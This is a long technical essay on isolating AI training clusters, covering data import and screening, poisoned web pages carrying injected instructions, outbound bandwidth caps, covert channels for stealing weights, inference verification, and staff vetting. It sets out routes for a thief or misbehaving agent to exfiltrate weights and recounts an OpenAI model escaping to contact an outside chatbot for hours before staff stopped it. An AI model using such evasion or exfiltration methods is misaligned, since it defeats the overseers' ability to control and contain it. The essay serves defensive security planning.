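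Write-once tape is a weaker barrier than a finalised disc because the drive, though it refuses to overwrite existing data, will still add new data in the unused space at the end of the tape. Each cartridge also contains a small memory chip where the drive records the tape's usage. The chip holds only some kilobytes, but that is enough for an encryption key, which needs 32 bytes. A cautious operator would therefore keep or destroy every cartridge that has been inside the air gap.

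Reusable drives are convenient but carry the greatest risk. If the inside computer can write to the drive, the drive can carry data out. The Australian Signals Directorate allows rewritable media if the receiving system can enforce read-only access, for example with a write-blocker. This device sits between the drive and the computer and blocks write commands. The directorate warns that such mechanisms can fail, so it also requires staff to wipe the drive after each transfer.

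Wiping is slow and not entirely reliable. Overwriting a 20-terabyte hard drive at 250 megabytes per second takes about 22 hours, and reading it back to verify takes another 22. Flash drives need at least two passes because they spread data over spare memory blocks, and even then some blocks may not be overwritten. For this reason, the Australian rules forbid downgrading a SECRET or TOP SECRET flash drive after wiping it. The simplest policy for a cluster is to keep every drive that enters it.

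| Route | Capacity of one item | Speed of one device | Labour | Risk of carrying data back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s diode | No fixed limit | 1,250 MB/s | Low after installation | None over the link if the hardware is sound |
| Write-once disc | 100 GB | About 18 MB/s | Very high | Very low if finalised |
| Write-once LTO-9 tape | 18 TB | 400 MB/s | Low | Unused tape and memory chip |
| Reusable hard drive | 20 TB | About 250 MB/s | Low, plus wiping | High unless it stays inside |

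A USB stick also contains a small processor, which an attacker can reprogram so that the stick poses as a keyboard and types commands. An optical disc has no processor, so it can't be altered in this way. The Australian Signals Directorate has staff wipe even new media before first use, partly because it may come with malicious code, but wiping the storage would not repair a reprogrammed processor.

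NCC Group advertises its diode as "more secure than an air gap" because people make mistakes when they extract, clean and carry data by hand. This is partly right for regular imports of many terabytes, since anyone handling ten thousand discs is likely to mislabel some or put them in the wrong machine. A diode removes that handling, but it stays connected day and night, so a harmful file that gets past the automatic checks can enter with nobody present. For a small monthly import, discs handled by two careful people are probably safer.

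### How long two imports take

Take an import of 50 terabytes of training data and another of one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of saved web pages, the kind of store that OpenAI's models now browse. The crossing time is the amount of data in bits divided by the speed of the link:

50 TB: 4 × 10¹⁴ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours

1 PB: 8 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

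The table compares this with the other routes. It gives the time for one device to write the data, using the speeds above.

| Route | 50 TB of training data | 1 PB of web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Diode at 10 Gbit/s | 11 hours | 9 days |
| Diode at 1 Gbit/s | 4.6 days | 93 days |
| Write-once discs, 100 GB | 500 discs, 32 days | 10,000 discs, 21 months |
| LTO-9 tape, 18 TB | 3 tapes, 35 hours | 56 tapes, 29 days |
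| Hard drives, 20 TB | 3 drives, 56 hours | 50 drives, 46 days |

The diode's speed depends on the approval the operator wants. secunet describes its *SINA OneWay H* as the only diode approved for SECRET and NATO SECRET, and it transfers at most 1 Gbit/s. Error correction that adds 10 percent more data would increase the transfer times at 10 Gbit/s to about 12 hours and 10 days.

Physical media also have to be read inside, which takes about as long as writing them, although staff can start reading the first tape while the second is still being written. More devices shorten both jobs. Ten tape drives on each side would write the petabyte in about three days and read it in another three. Fifty hard drives written at the same time would be full in under a day.

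Adding devices helps less with discs. Twenty disc writers would need 32 days to write the petabyte. If loading, labelling and unloading take one minute per disc, handling alone takes 167 hours on each side of the boundary.

The first import is the largest. If one percent of the saved pages change each day, the daily update is 10 terabytes. Sending it through a 10 Gbit/s diode takes just over two hours. It also fits on a single tape, but would need 100 discs. Discs are therefore practical for patches, programs and small datasets, and a diode or tape is better for bulk data.

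### Checking can take longer than crossing

None of these times include checking the data. A machine that scans 100 megabytes per second would need nearly six days for the 50 terabytes and 116 days for the petabyte. Thirteen such machines would keep pace with the diode, and a developer that can afford a frontier cluster can easily buy them. A system that handles files one at a time is a bigger obstacle. At two megabytes per page, the petabyte contains 500 million saved pages, and a station that checks a million files a day would need more than 16 months to process them.

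Screening text for harmful meaning takes much more computing than searching for known malware. Thiergart and colleagues require automated detection for everything a model might read, including text, images, sound, video and code. One way is to have another language model read the material. If each saved page contains 10 kilobytes of actual text, the petabyte comes to about 1.25 trillion tokens. At RAND's 2024 ceiling of half a cent per thousand tokens, one reading would cost about $6 million.

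The smaller import is more expensive to read, because training data can be nearly all text. Fifty terabytes of plain English is about 12.5 trillion tokens, which would cost over $60 million to read at the same rate. A developer would probably screen everything with a small, cheap model and use the better model only on passages flagged as suspicious. An attacker would then only have to get a passage past the small model, because the better model would never check it.

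Human review is the slowest step. If the software flags one in a thousand of 500 million pages, reviewers have 500,000 to read. At a minute per page, that takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of work for one person. Thiergart and colleagues therefore allow an organisation to review only a sample of the quarantined material, as long as the sample is large enough to show whether the detection works. Unreviewed pages should stay in quarantine, so a high rate of false alarms leaves the developer with less training data and takes up reviewers' time.

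### What still gets in

Malicious software can cross a diode if the station approves it, just as it has repeatedly entered isolated networks on removable media. Once inside, it could delete checkpoints, corrupt a training run or wait for an outgoing drive. An attacker can also keep sending it instructions in later imports without receiving a reply.

Poisoned training data is harder to detect than malware because it contains no program. An attacker might publish thousands of ordinary-looking pages in which a rare phrase always comes before a certain kind of faulty code. A model trained on them could learn to write the faulty code whenever the phrase appears. The pages are valid text, so they pass the malware scan and survive conversion. Their hashes also match, because nobody altered the pages after the station approved them.

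Saved web pages bring a further risk because agents read them while they work. A page can contain text that looks like an instruction, such as an order to ignore previous rules and change a file. Once the page is in the store, the attack needs no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of inputs that target models used to review code or harden systems. If the transfer station uses a language model to screen incoming text, that model can be manipulated in the same way.

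The SL5 Standard treats all of this as malicious code but does not claim to stop it. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection "an open research problem" and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They require organisations to invest in detection research, and list the feasibility of detection among their main open questions.

In the meantime, they suggest measures that limit the damage from mistakes. The organisation keeps samples of attacks it has caught and uses them to improve its detectors. It also records which version of a detector screened which data, so that it can scan old imports again when a better version appears. Rescanning helps with stored web pages, which staff can delete. It helps less with a finished model, because deleting a poisoned page does not remove what the model learned from it, and the developer may have to retrain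 from an earlier checkpoint.

Choosing sources carefully may do more to keep out poisoned data than adding another scanner. A developer could prefer web pages saved before anyone had much reason to poison them, limit how much of the training data comes from any one website, and keep anonymous contributions out of the most sensitive training runs. Each restriction reduces the data available for training, and none would stop a state that controls a trusted source from poisoning it.

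### Security patches arrive late

Patches for an isolated cluster's own software are also delayed. TrueFoundry describes monthly to quarterly updates, so a patch released at a random time waits an average of 15 days on a monthly schedule, or 45 days on a quarterly one, before anyone begins testing it. Glasswall acknowledges that regular patching is difficult in air-gapped networks. It offers file conversion as a partial answer because a converter, unlike an antivirus scanner, does not need a constantly updated list of known threats.

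Sending updates through a data diode causes little of the delay in patching a cluster. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* lists Windows patches and antivirus updates among the traffic its diodes carry at up to 10 Gbit/s. At that top speed, a five-gigabyte update would cross in four seconds. Most of the wait comes from batching patches, testing them and finding time to restart machines during a training run.

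A late patch is less dangerous behind an air gap than in an ordinary company, because attackers on the internet can't reach the unpatched machine. But an agent that can run code inside the cluster can reach it, and OpenAI's agents showed that they could find flaws without help.

The saved web pages can make this worse. Security researchers often publish a detailed description of a flaw once a patch is available. If the weekly import of pages includes that description before the monthly batch brings in the patch, the agents can read how to break into the machines around them. The station should therefore hold back pages about a flaw until the patch is installed. This is easy for official security notices but harder for discussions scattered across forums and code repositories.

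Installing every patch immediately would create a different danger, because attackers sometimes take over a software project and send out a malicious update. Outside users may discover this within days, so a cluster that waits a week may avoid installing it. A reasonable compromise would be to rush patches for the sandboxes, the internal firewalls and the programs that open incoming files, and let most other updates wait. Even urgent patches should go through signature checks and a short test on a spare machine, because a bad patch to a sandbox could let every agent in the cluster escape.

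## Letting answers, results and weights out

A cluster is useful only if some data can leave it. Employees need answers, researchers need experimental results, and the developer eventually wants the finished model. Even a screen inside the building is an outgoing path, because people can read it and repeat the information outside. The operator therefore has to decide what may leave, how fast, and who or what checks it first.

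Exports are harder to check than imports because staff have to look for secrets hidden inside harmless material, as well as for harmful material. The table ranks the main outputs by size for a model with one terabyte of weights, assuming four bytes per token and 500 tokens per answer.

| Output | Approximate size | How well someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, status signal | A few bits | Very well: a program allows only listed values |
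| Test scores, training curves | Kilobytes | Well, if the operator limits the number of digits |
| Answer to a question | 2 kilobytes | A person can read it but cannot rule out a hidden message |
| Program code | Kilobytes to megabytes | Tests and review catch many faults but not all |
| Research report or plan | 10 kilobytes to 1 megabyte | An expert may need hours |
| Logs and diagnostics | Gigabytes | Poorly: there is too much to read, and much of it looks random |
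| Training updates | About a terabyte | Only by repeating part of the calculation |
| Finished model | A terabyte or more | A hash identifies the file, but nobody can read off what the model will do |

Even a test score can carry hidden data. A score such as 87.3 needs only three digits. If a program prints it with 15, the other 12 can hold about 40 bits of other data, so seven such scores can hold an encryption key. Rounding the scores removes nearly all of that space.

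*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet standard, warns that a model's internal representations and privileged diagnostics can be valuable in themselves. One example is the list of scores a model gives to every possible next token. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per score, the list takes up 200 kilobytes for each token of text. Someone training an imitation can learn more from those scores than from the text alone, so the scores should not leave the isolated cluster.

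### The outbound bandwidth limit

Weights are much larger than most of what a cluster has to send out, and this gives the operator a simple defence. Thiergart and colleagues require a physical cap on the speed of everything that leaves a Weight Enclave, the inner zone that holds the weights. The time a thief needs is

t = size ÷ rate

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the two example rates give:

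1 Mbit/s: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

100 Mbit/s: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

An operator calculates the cap on the outbound data rate from the size of the smallest copy worth stealing and how long the model must stay secret. If that copy is one terabyte, a cap of about 250 kbit/s protects it for a year, even if nobody notices the theft. At 100 Mbit/s, the guards would have less than a day to notice it.

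The bandwidth cap has to be in the hardware, because an intruder who takes over a fast network switch can remove a software limit. A port whose circuits cannot run faster than 1 Mbit/s stays slow whatever the software does. Thiergart and colleagues add monitoring and a running count of the data that has left. The NIST rule they build on also calls for regular exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out themselves.

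Plain text needs little capacity, but the way a service delivers it can greatly increase the traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a device for checking an AI data centre's traffic under a future treaty. They estimate that streaming an answer adds about 200 bytes of packaging to every token. With four bytes of text per token, this multiplies the traffic by about 50.

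| Traffic | Rate needed | Time to steal 1 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 100 answers each in an eight-hour day, each answer sent whole | 0.56 Mbit/s | 5.5 months |
| The same answers streamed token by token | 28 Mbit/s | 3.3 days |
| 100 million users, 10 answers each per day, each answer sent whole | 185 Mbit/s | 12 hours |
| 100,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second | 160 Mbit/s | 14 hours |
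| The same agents, each sending one 1,000-token plan per hour | 0.9 Mbit/s | 3.4 months |

These are averages, and at busy times the answers would have to queue. A large company could still work behind a 1 Mbit/s cap if employees waited a few seconds for each complete answer, but a public service could not. Thiergart and colleagues say the method assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and they call for other controls where it isn't.

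The agents are the difficult case, because the SL5 Standard is meant mainly for automated research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing "thinking tokens" (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), combining results, and keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. If nine-tenths of the agents' text is reasoning, removing it cuts the traffic to 16 Mbit/s, which is still enough to send the weights out in under six days. Sending only short plans brings the rate below 1 Mbit/s. Because the reasoning would stay inside the enclave, any program that monitors it for signs of misbehaviour would have to run there too.

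### How a thief could get around the limit

A thief might first shrink the file. Ordinary compression does little because weights look almost random, but rounding each weight from 8 bits to 4 halves the file, so at 1 Mbit/s the theft takes 46 days instead of 93. The rounded copy would probably perform somewhat worse, though a thief with enough computers could repair part of the damage by further training. The operator should therefore base the cap on the size of the rounded copy.

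Stealing the weights slowly helps the thief only if the bandwidth cap is high. A thief who uses only 1% of a 1 Mbit/s link, to avoid setting off an alarm, needs about 25 years to copy them. On a 100 Mbit/s link, 1% is 1 Mbit/s, which is enough to copy the weights in 93 days with hardly a visible change in traffic.

A thief can get around even a low cap on each link by splitting the theft across several enclaves. If four enclaves hold the same model and each has its own 1 Mbit/s link, a thief can take a quarter of the weights from each and finish in 23 days. The operator therefore has to set one combined cap for all links out of places that hold copies of the same model, including backups.

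A thief may not need the weights, because they can use distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. The imitation is usually weaker than the original. A 1 Mbit/s link can carry a hundred gigabytes of answers, or about 25 billion tokens, in just over nine days, and the traffic looks normal because it consists of real answers. Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the assets to protect because of the risk of distillation. The obvious remedy is to limit how many questions each person or program may ask.

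### Checking what leaves

A data rate that is slow for transferring weights is still far too fast for people to review all the output. One megabit per second amounts to 10.8 gigabytes a day, or about two billion words. Reading all of it would take some 17,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. An operator who required human review of everything could let out only about 180 bits per second for each reader on duty.

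That might be worth it for the most dangerous models, because even a very small output can do serious harm. A 256-bit key crosses a 1 Mbit/s link in about a quarter of a millisecond. A 500-word message takes about 24 milliseconds, and it could persuade an employee to get around the network's limits by skipping a check, carrying a drive out or running a program on a connected laptop. Research ideas are also short, and RAND's study of how to protect them lists 44 ways to attack them.

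Programs can do part of the checking. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check on the model's outputs that would lengthen the time needed to steal the weights covertly from minutes or hours to days or years. A language model normally picks each token at random from several likely ones, and an intruder who controls the picking can hide data in the choices. To check an answer, a separate computer with the same question, weights and random numbers can repeat the calculation and see whether the choices match.

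An intruder who replaces answers with pieces of the weights can use the whole 1 Mbit/s. If the intruder has to write plausible text and hides one bit in each 32-bit token, the rate falls to about 31 kbit/s, and sending a terabyte takes eight years. However, exact repetition is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. The checker has to allow for small differences, and an intruder can hide data within them.

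A sender can hide data in the packets that carry an answer by varying the delay between them, filling the padding in short packets, or choosing meaningful values for header fields that are supposed to be random. Cankaya and colleagues put an "active warden" in the path, a device that receives each packet, overwrites the fields the sender could set freely with new random values, and sends the packet on at a time the warden sets. Their design also records a hash of everything that passes, so that an inspector can later demand the original and check it against the hash.

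Under a treaty, neither side would trust the other's random numbers, so each commits to a value in advance and the device combines the two. A developer guarding its own cluster can instead use one random source that the cluster cannot influence.

The warden does not alter the contents of a message, so Cankaya and colleagues rely on rules to restrict contents that nobody can recompute, such as GPU temperatures, fan speeds and precise timestamps. An operator with a strict policy would keep such readings inside and send out only an alarm when one goes out of range.

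### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a facility designed around these problems from the start. The facility would run trained models but not train new ones. The design is meant to give SL5 protection to the weights, the algorithms, and the questions and answers.

The design divides the system into strictly separate partitions, or "realms". Data diodes control the flow between them, and fixed protocols govern what may cross. With these components, a question would probably take the following route. An outside machine puts it into a fixed format and sends it through an inward diode. A simple checker in the first partition rejects anything malformed and passes the rest to the partition that holds the weights. The model's answer goes to an output partition, where another checker enforces a maximum length and an allowed format before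 an outward diode releases it. The outside machine matches the answer to the question by a number attached to both.

Two data diodes pointing in opposite directions still form a loop. An attacker could send instructions in as questions and collect secrets as answers, and an agent inside could use the same loop to talk to an accomplice. But separating input from output helps because nothing enters through the output route, so someone outside cannot connect directly to the output partition and take it over. An attack has to pass through every stage in order, and each stage can be simple enough to examine completely.

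RAND wants formal verification for the protocols between realms and formal methods for the other critical components. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design obeys its specification for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Such proofs become very laborious for large programs, which is one reason RAND keeps features to a minimum and follows a "concept-to-circuit" method, working from the overall purpose down to the hardware. A proof could show that no message exceeds its permitted length, but not that an answer is true or harmless, because nobody knows how to specify that formally.

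*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 talk by Comer (RAND) and Young, describes very similar choices. They started from the losses that a data centre must prevent and cut every step and feature it could do without. Their design tolerates delays and runs intermittently. It uses custom equipment and fixed software, has no networking, restricts what people may physically bring in, and needs very few staff on site. They compare it to a factory, and conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". The slides give no measurements to support this, but OpenAI's experience with its filtered connections suggests the same.

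These restrictions rule out most commercial work. RAND says limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A system like the one in the talk is a slightly odd fit for emergency response, since a delayed answer may be useless in a crisis. It would suit planning and analysis better than minute-by-minute decisions.

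RAND considers the necessary technologies proven and says operators could start building now. But it also asks for detailed design work and prototypes first, so its claim seems to apply to the separate components and not yet to a complete working centre.

### Training across isolated sites

RAND's centre has little to send because it is never used for training. A developer may want to spread a large training run over several data centres if no single site can get enough electricity, and those sites would have to exchange far more than text.

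The SL5 Standard makes it very difficult to train one model across several enclaves, because enclaves have no direct network links to one another and any transfer too large for the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. In ordinary distributed training, each site processes its own share of the data and calculates a small change to every weight. The sites average these updates before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights and one byte per update, each site sends a terabyte per step. If a step takes ten seconds, that requires 800 Gbit/s. A 1 Mbit/s link would take 93 days to send the updates for one step.

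Thiergart and colleagues suggest an alternative they call speculative, in which sites doing reinforcement learning exchange updates once a day on physical media. The sites would start from the same weights and train separately for a day, each on its own tasks. Each would then write its accumulated changes to an encrypted drive, send the drive by courier, and combine the incoming updates with its own.

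A hard drive that runs at 250 megabytes per second takes 67 minutes to write a terabyte, and reading it at the far end takes another 67. With a five-hour journey, a one-terabyte update is ready to use a little over seven hours after copying began. In the meantime, the cluster can stand idle, or it can carry on and later merge an update that is already out of date. Using several drives at once shortens only the copying.

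The larger doubt is whether the training would still work. A day contains 8,640 ten-second steps, so the sites would go thousands of steps without comparing results. Their models would drift apart, and the average of two models that have drifted far enough can be worse than either. Reinforcement learning may tolerate this better than pre-training, because the cluster spends much of its time running the model on tasks and less of it changing the weights. Finding out would require a test on a large model.

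Couriers would also have to carry many drives. If every site sends a drive to every other site each day, n sites need n(n − 1) drives a day, which is 6 for three sites and 90 for ten. Sending everything through a central site reduces the 90 to 18 but adds a second journey. Even three sites would ship more than 2,000 drives a year, each with valuable contents, and people grow careless with daily tasks.

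Encrypting the drives does not stop a bad update from spreading. If a spy or a misbehaving agent controls one site, that site's changes reach all the others within a day, and the altered numbers look like legitimate ones. The receiving site could repeat a random sample of the sender's work and compare the results, but this takes computing power, and the sender must also send its tasks and records.

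A commenter on Naci's LessWrong post about monitoring AI computing suggested checking that the hash of the data leaving one monitored site matches the hash of the data arriving at the next. This would expose a swapped or altered drive, but not one that somebody had secretly copied on the way.

The simplest option for a developer that takes the rule seriously is to train each protected model at one site, chosen by how much power is available there.

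### Releasing a finished model

A finished model has to leave on a drive for the same reason. Staff would first pick a checkpoint and extract only the weights, then test that exact file inside the cluster and record its hash.

Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people to approve any operation on protected weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest of the standard's five clearances. Cryptography can enforce this if each person holds only part of a key. After approval, staff would write an encrypted copy of the weights to new drives, and couriers would take the drives to an ordinary data centre. Technicians there would check the hash and signature, load the model, and connect it to customers.

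Most of the protection ends when those servers decrypt the weights. The building may have no radio shielding, many more people can reach the machines, and there is no low cap on outgoing data. Cankaya and colleagues give 100 Gbit/s as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre, which is 100,000 times the 1 Mbit/s cap. If customers use the model as an agent, it also gets the internet access that the developer withheld during training.

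An air gap therefore protects a model only until it is released. That can still be quite valuable, since the developer gains months to test the model, and the methods and unreleased successors stay isolated. But if the purpose was to keep that model away from foreign states, releasing it to ordinary servers gives up most of what the isolation achieved.

Weights can keep some protection after they leave the cluster. Anthropic has described "confidential inference" as part of its effort to protect the weights of its Claude models. In this approach, data is readable only inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy. In a design by Nvidia, a developer delivers a fully encrypted model to a customer's own machines, which must prove that their hardware and software are approved.

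Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one such scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE published in September. The customer's server asks a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, for a single-use challenge. The server's chips sign a reply that includes the challenge and a measurement of the running software. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and unrevoked and that the reply is fresh, then encrypts the key so that only that server can open it. If any check fails, the server gets no key. The developer can also withdraw access later.

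All 91 checks in the public test suite use artificial evidence, so passing them shows that the program's logic works but does not verify any particular machine. OPAQUE reports separate trials on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware. Physical key extraction is a harder problem, because an attacker who has taken a signing key from a chip can produce valid signatures that the broker cannot distinguish from the chip's own. Researchers have carried out physical attacks on chips of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand. Withdrawing access also does not help once someone has copied the decrypted weights.

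*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a stronger replacement called a secure weight module. This device would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant case, run no general-purpose software, and connect to the outside only through a minimal interface enforced by hardware. If engineers can build it, a thief in an ordinary data centre would face a barrier much like the edge of a Weight Enclave. It would do less against a misbehaving agent, because the agent's commands would leave through the same interface as its answers.

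## Staff on site

An air gap also cuts off remote access for most of the people who run a cluster. In an ordinary data centre, a small crew looks after the machines on site, and nearly everyone else works over the network from an office, home or a supplier's support desk. Behind an air gap, these remote staff have to come inside the boundary or hand their work to someone who is already there.

### Which jobs move inside

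| Job | Ordinary cluster | Isolated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Researchers start jobs and read results from anywhere | Researchers use terminals in secured rooms |
| Debugging | An engineer logs in when a run stalls, often at night | An engineer on shift does the work |
| Administration | One team manages many sites | The administrators work inside the isolated network |
| Hardware repair | Local technicians, often with remote guidance | Vetted technicians, in pairs |
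| Incident response | Security staff can cut off a machine from a distance | Security staff are inside day and night |
| Vendor support | The manufacturer logs in or receives error records | The manufacturer's engineer visits under escort |

OpenAI's offline training avoids most of this. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, the company's researchers still direct their experiments remotely, and only the models have lost access to the live internet.

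Incident response suffers most from the loss of remote access, because it can't wait for someone to travel. Even with remote access, stopping a model can take hours, as Clubic's account of an OpenAI model's escape on 20 September shows. A top-priority alert reached OpenAI's staff less than 12 minutes after the model received its first reply from an outside chatbot, and a reviewer picked it up three minutes later. The model kept working for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Most of the delay came after a person had seen the alert, so each shift at an isolated site needs both somebody to watch the screens and somebody with the authority to stop a run.

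Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that companies should be able to manually turn off a model's network access during risky tests, as Gold reports in *What went wrong*.

### A failed accelerator, from alarm to replacement

When an accelerator in an ordinary cluster reports memory errors during a training run, software stops the run, replaces the affected server with a spare and restarts from the last checkpoint. An engineer, perhaps at home, logs in to read the error records and reset the chip. If the errors return, a technician in the data hall swaps the part. The manufacturer takes back the old part and the error records, and sends a replacement under warranty.

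The automatic restart works the same way in an isolated cluster, but an engineer has to diagnose the fault by reading the error records at a terminal inside. The manufacturer cannot log in to examine an unfamiliar fault. Error records are among the hardest outputs to check for hidden data, so the developer would have to release a short extract or invite one of the manufacturer's engineers to the site.

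Under the SL5 Standard, that visitor needs a continuous escort who holds the highest of the standard's five staff clearances, and the site must log everything the visitor does. The visitor probably can't bring a laptop, so the diagnostic tools have to already be on site.

Spare parts should come from a store inside the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to inspect critical hardware before first use, with methods such as X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing. They also want developers to test a sample of new accelerators, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned code. These checks are easier to do on a whole delivery than on a single chip while a server stands idle.

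Two people then fit the part, since nobody may be alone in the secured area. They have to open a shielded rack, which the SL5 Standard requires around machines that process protected weights. The standard specifies 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The new accelerator must authenticate cryptographically to the others before they exchange data with it, so somebody presumably has to enrol it first. Some accelerators may also erase their secrets when their sensors detect tampering, and a clumsy repair could trigger this.

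The failed part is harder to get rid of. An accelerator's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but flash chips on the board keep firmware and settings, and the server's drives may hold pieces of a checkpoint. Wiping flash memory is unreliable, and a broken drive may not respond to commands, so the safest course is for staff to shred the failed part on site and record its serial number.

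Server makers already sell contracts that let customers keep their failed drives. Accelerators cost far more than drives, so a developer would rather remove the flash chips and return the rest. The developer should settle in the purchase contract whether the warranty covers a board with missing chips.

### How often the hardware fails

The best-known public count of training interruptions is in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, which is old for this field. Over 54 days, a training run on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops. It attributed about 78 percent of the other 419, or about six stops a day, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

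The table scales that rate to larger clusters. The staff figures assume that two people spend two hours on each fault and that each works 1,760 hours a year.

| Chips | Hardware stops per day | Average gap between stops | Full-time repair staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 6 | 4 hours | 5 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 39 minutes | 31 |
| 500,000 | 185 | 8 minutes | 153 |

Even the smallest of these clusters would need about ten people to keep two on duty day and night.

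The estimates are rough. Newer chips, liquid cooling and better software may have changed the failure rate in either direction. A reset clears some faults without a visit, but Meta counted only faults that interrupted the run, so a failed fan with a working backup would not be included. Meta also reported that the run needed significant manual intervention only three times, but this refers to restarting the training, and technicians would still have had to replace broken parts afterwards.

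Software can restart the run without technicians, so they can do repairs in batches. Meta's servers held eight chips each. With servers of that size, 37 failures a day in a cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 300 chips out of use each day. If technicians came only once a week, up to 2,100 chips would be waiting for repair, or about 2 percent of the cluster. A developer could buy that many spares and have a vetted crew make the repairs on fixed days, which would mean fewer escorted visits.

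### Who may enter

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close it is to the protected models and their security systems. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire. Checks and duties would increase with the level.

| Level | Checks | Duties |
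|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledging that the company monitors staff |
| SenL-2 | Much the same | The same |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel; accepting that some actions need two people |
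| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving the company |

Only people with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone, the secured area, without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The escort rule is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, because all terminals of the SL5 Network are in Red Zones and researchers have to enter one to run an experiment. If 50 of 1,000 researchers held SenL-5, each of them would have to escort 19 colleagues all day.

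A developer would therefore have to either clear most of its researchers to SenL-5, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as a level for custodians of the weights, or relax the escort rule for rooms that contain only terminals.

Every entrance to a Red Zone is a vestibule with two interlocking doors, sensors that detect a second person slipping through, and more than one identity check. If each person takes 30 seconds, 500 people would need more than four hours to pass through one vestibule, and the site would need nine vestibules to admit them within half an hour.

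Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras, microphones, video conferencing and wireless devices inside the facility. Read literally, the microphone ban rules out telephones, so a specialist in another office would have to guide a repair by typed messages. The wireless ban also covers many hearing aids and insulin pumps. US classified facilities usually decide on medical devices case by case, and a private developer would need a similar procedure.

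The rules also require guards close enough to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible outside approved containers, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it away. Staff cannot lock a running cluster in a safe, so the five-minute limit would probably apply. A data centre in a rural area can hardly rely on the local police to arrive that quickly.

### What a private employer cannot find out

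With an applicant's consent, an employer can check court records, credit history and former jobs. It cannot search the files of intelligence agencies, where a link to a foreign intelligence service would be most likely to show up. The US government's own vetting covers people who work for the government or on its behalf, according to the Office of Personnel Management definition quoted in RAND's annex on personnel vetting, so a developer without a suitable government contract generally can't put its staff through it.

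Private checks also give the person being checked less reason to tell the truth, because lying on a company's copy of the government's form may only lose them the job, while lying on the original is a federal crime. Some agencies use lie detectors for sensitive posts, but US law bars most private employers from using them.

State law can restrict private checks further. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether the monitoring they propose is feasible in states such as California and Illinois. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which the vestibules might use. Thiergart and colleagues also do not resolve how to screen foreign citizens and staff in offices abroad to an equivalent standard.

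Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and list it among their main open questions. They suggest that developers may need classified government contracts, shared information about individuals, or new legal authority. Nevo also lists personnel security as a key need of his proposed national programme.

Government clearances are generally open only to US citizens, and many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. Top-secret clearances have often taken more than six months. To meet the SL5 Task Force's six-month target, developers would probably have to start clearing people well before they decide to switch to SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, developers are unlikely to reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research.

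### Moving the researchers or linking their offices

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them, wherever they are. He also doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

Adler's objection is strong against the strictest kind of air gap, in which no data line leaves the building. A developer with clusters in several regions would have to divide its researchers among them or keep moving people between sites. It would also have to persuade them to go, and researchers with lucrative offers elsewhere can refuse. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, reported in July 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses as high as nine figures.

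The SL5 design avoids much of this by having people work from shielded city offices with encrypted links to the data centre. Each office needs its own vestibules, vetted staff and guards, but its terminals don't have to store anything, so a burglar would find little data to steal.

For most developers, it is probably more workable to keep researchers in linked offices and a small permanent crew at each data centre. Moving everyone to the site makes sense only if the developer decides it cannot trust any long-distance link. Fewer people may be affected as models take over more of the experiments, though technicians would still have to replace parts.

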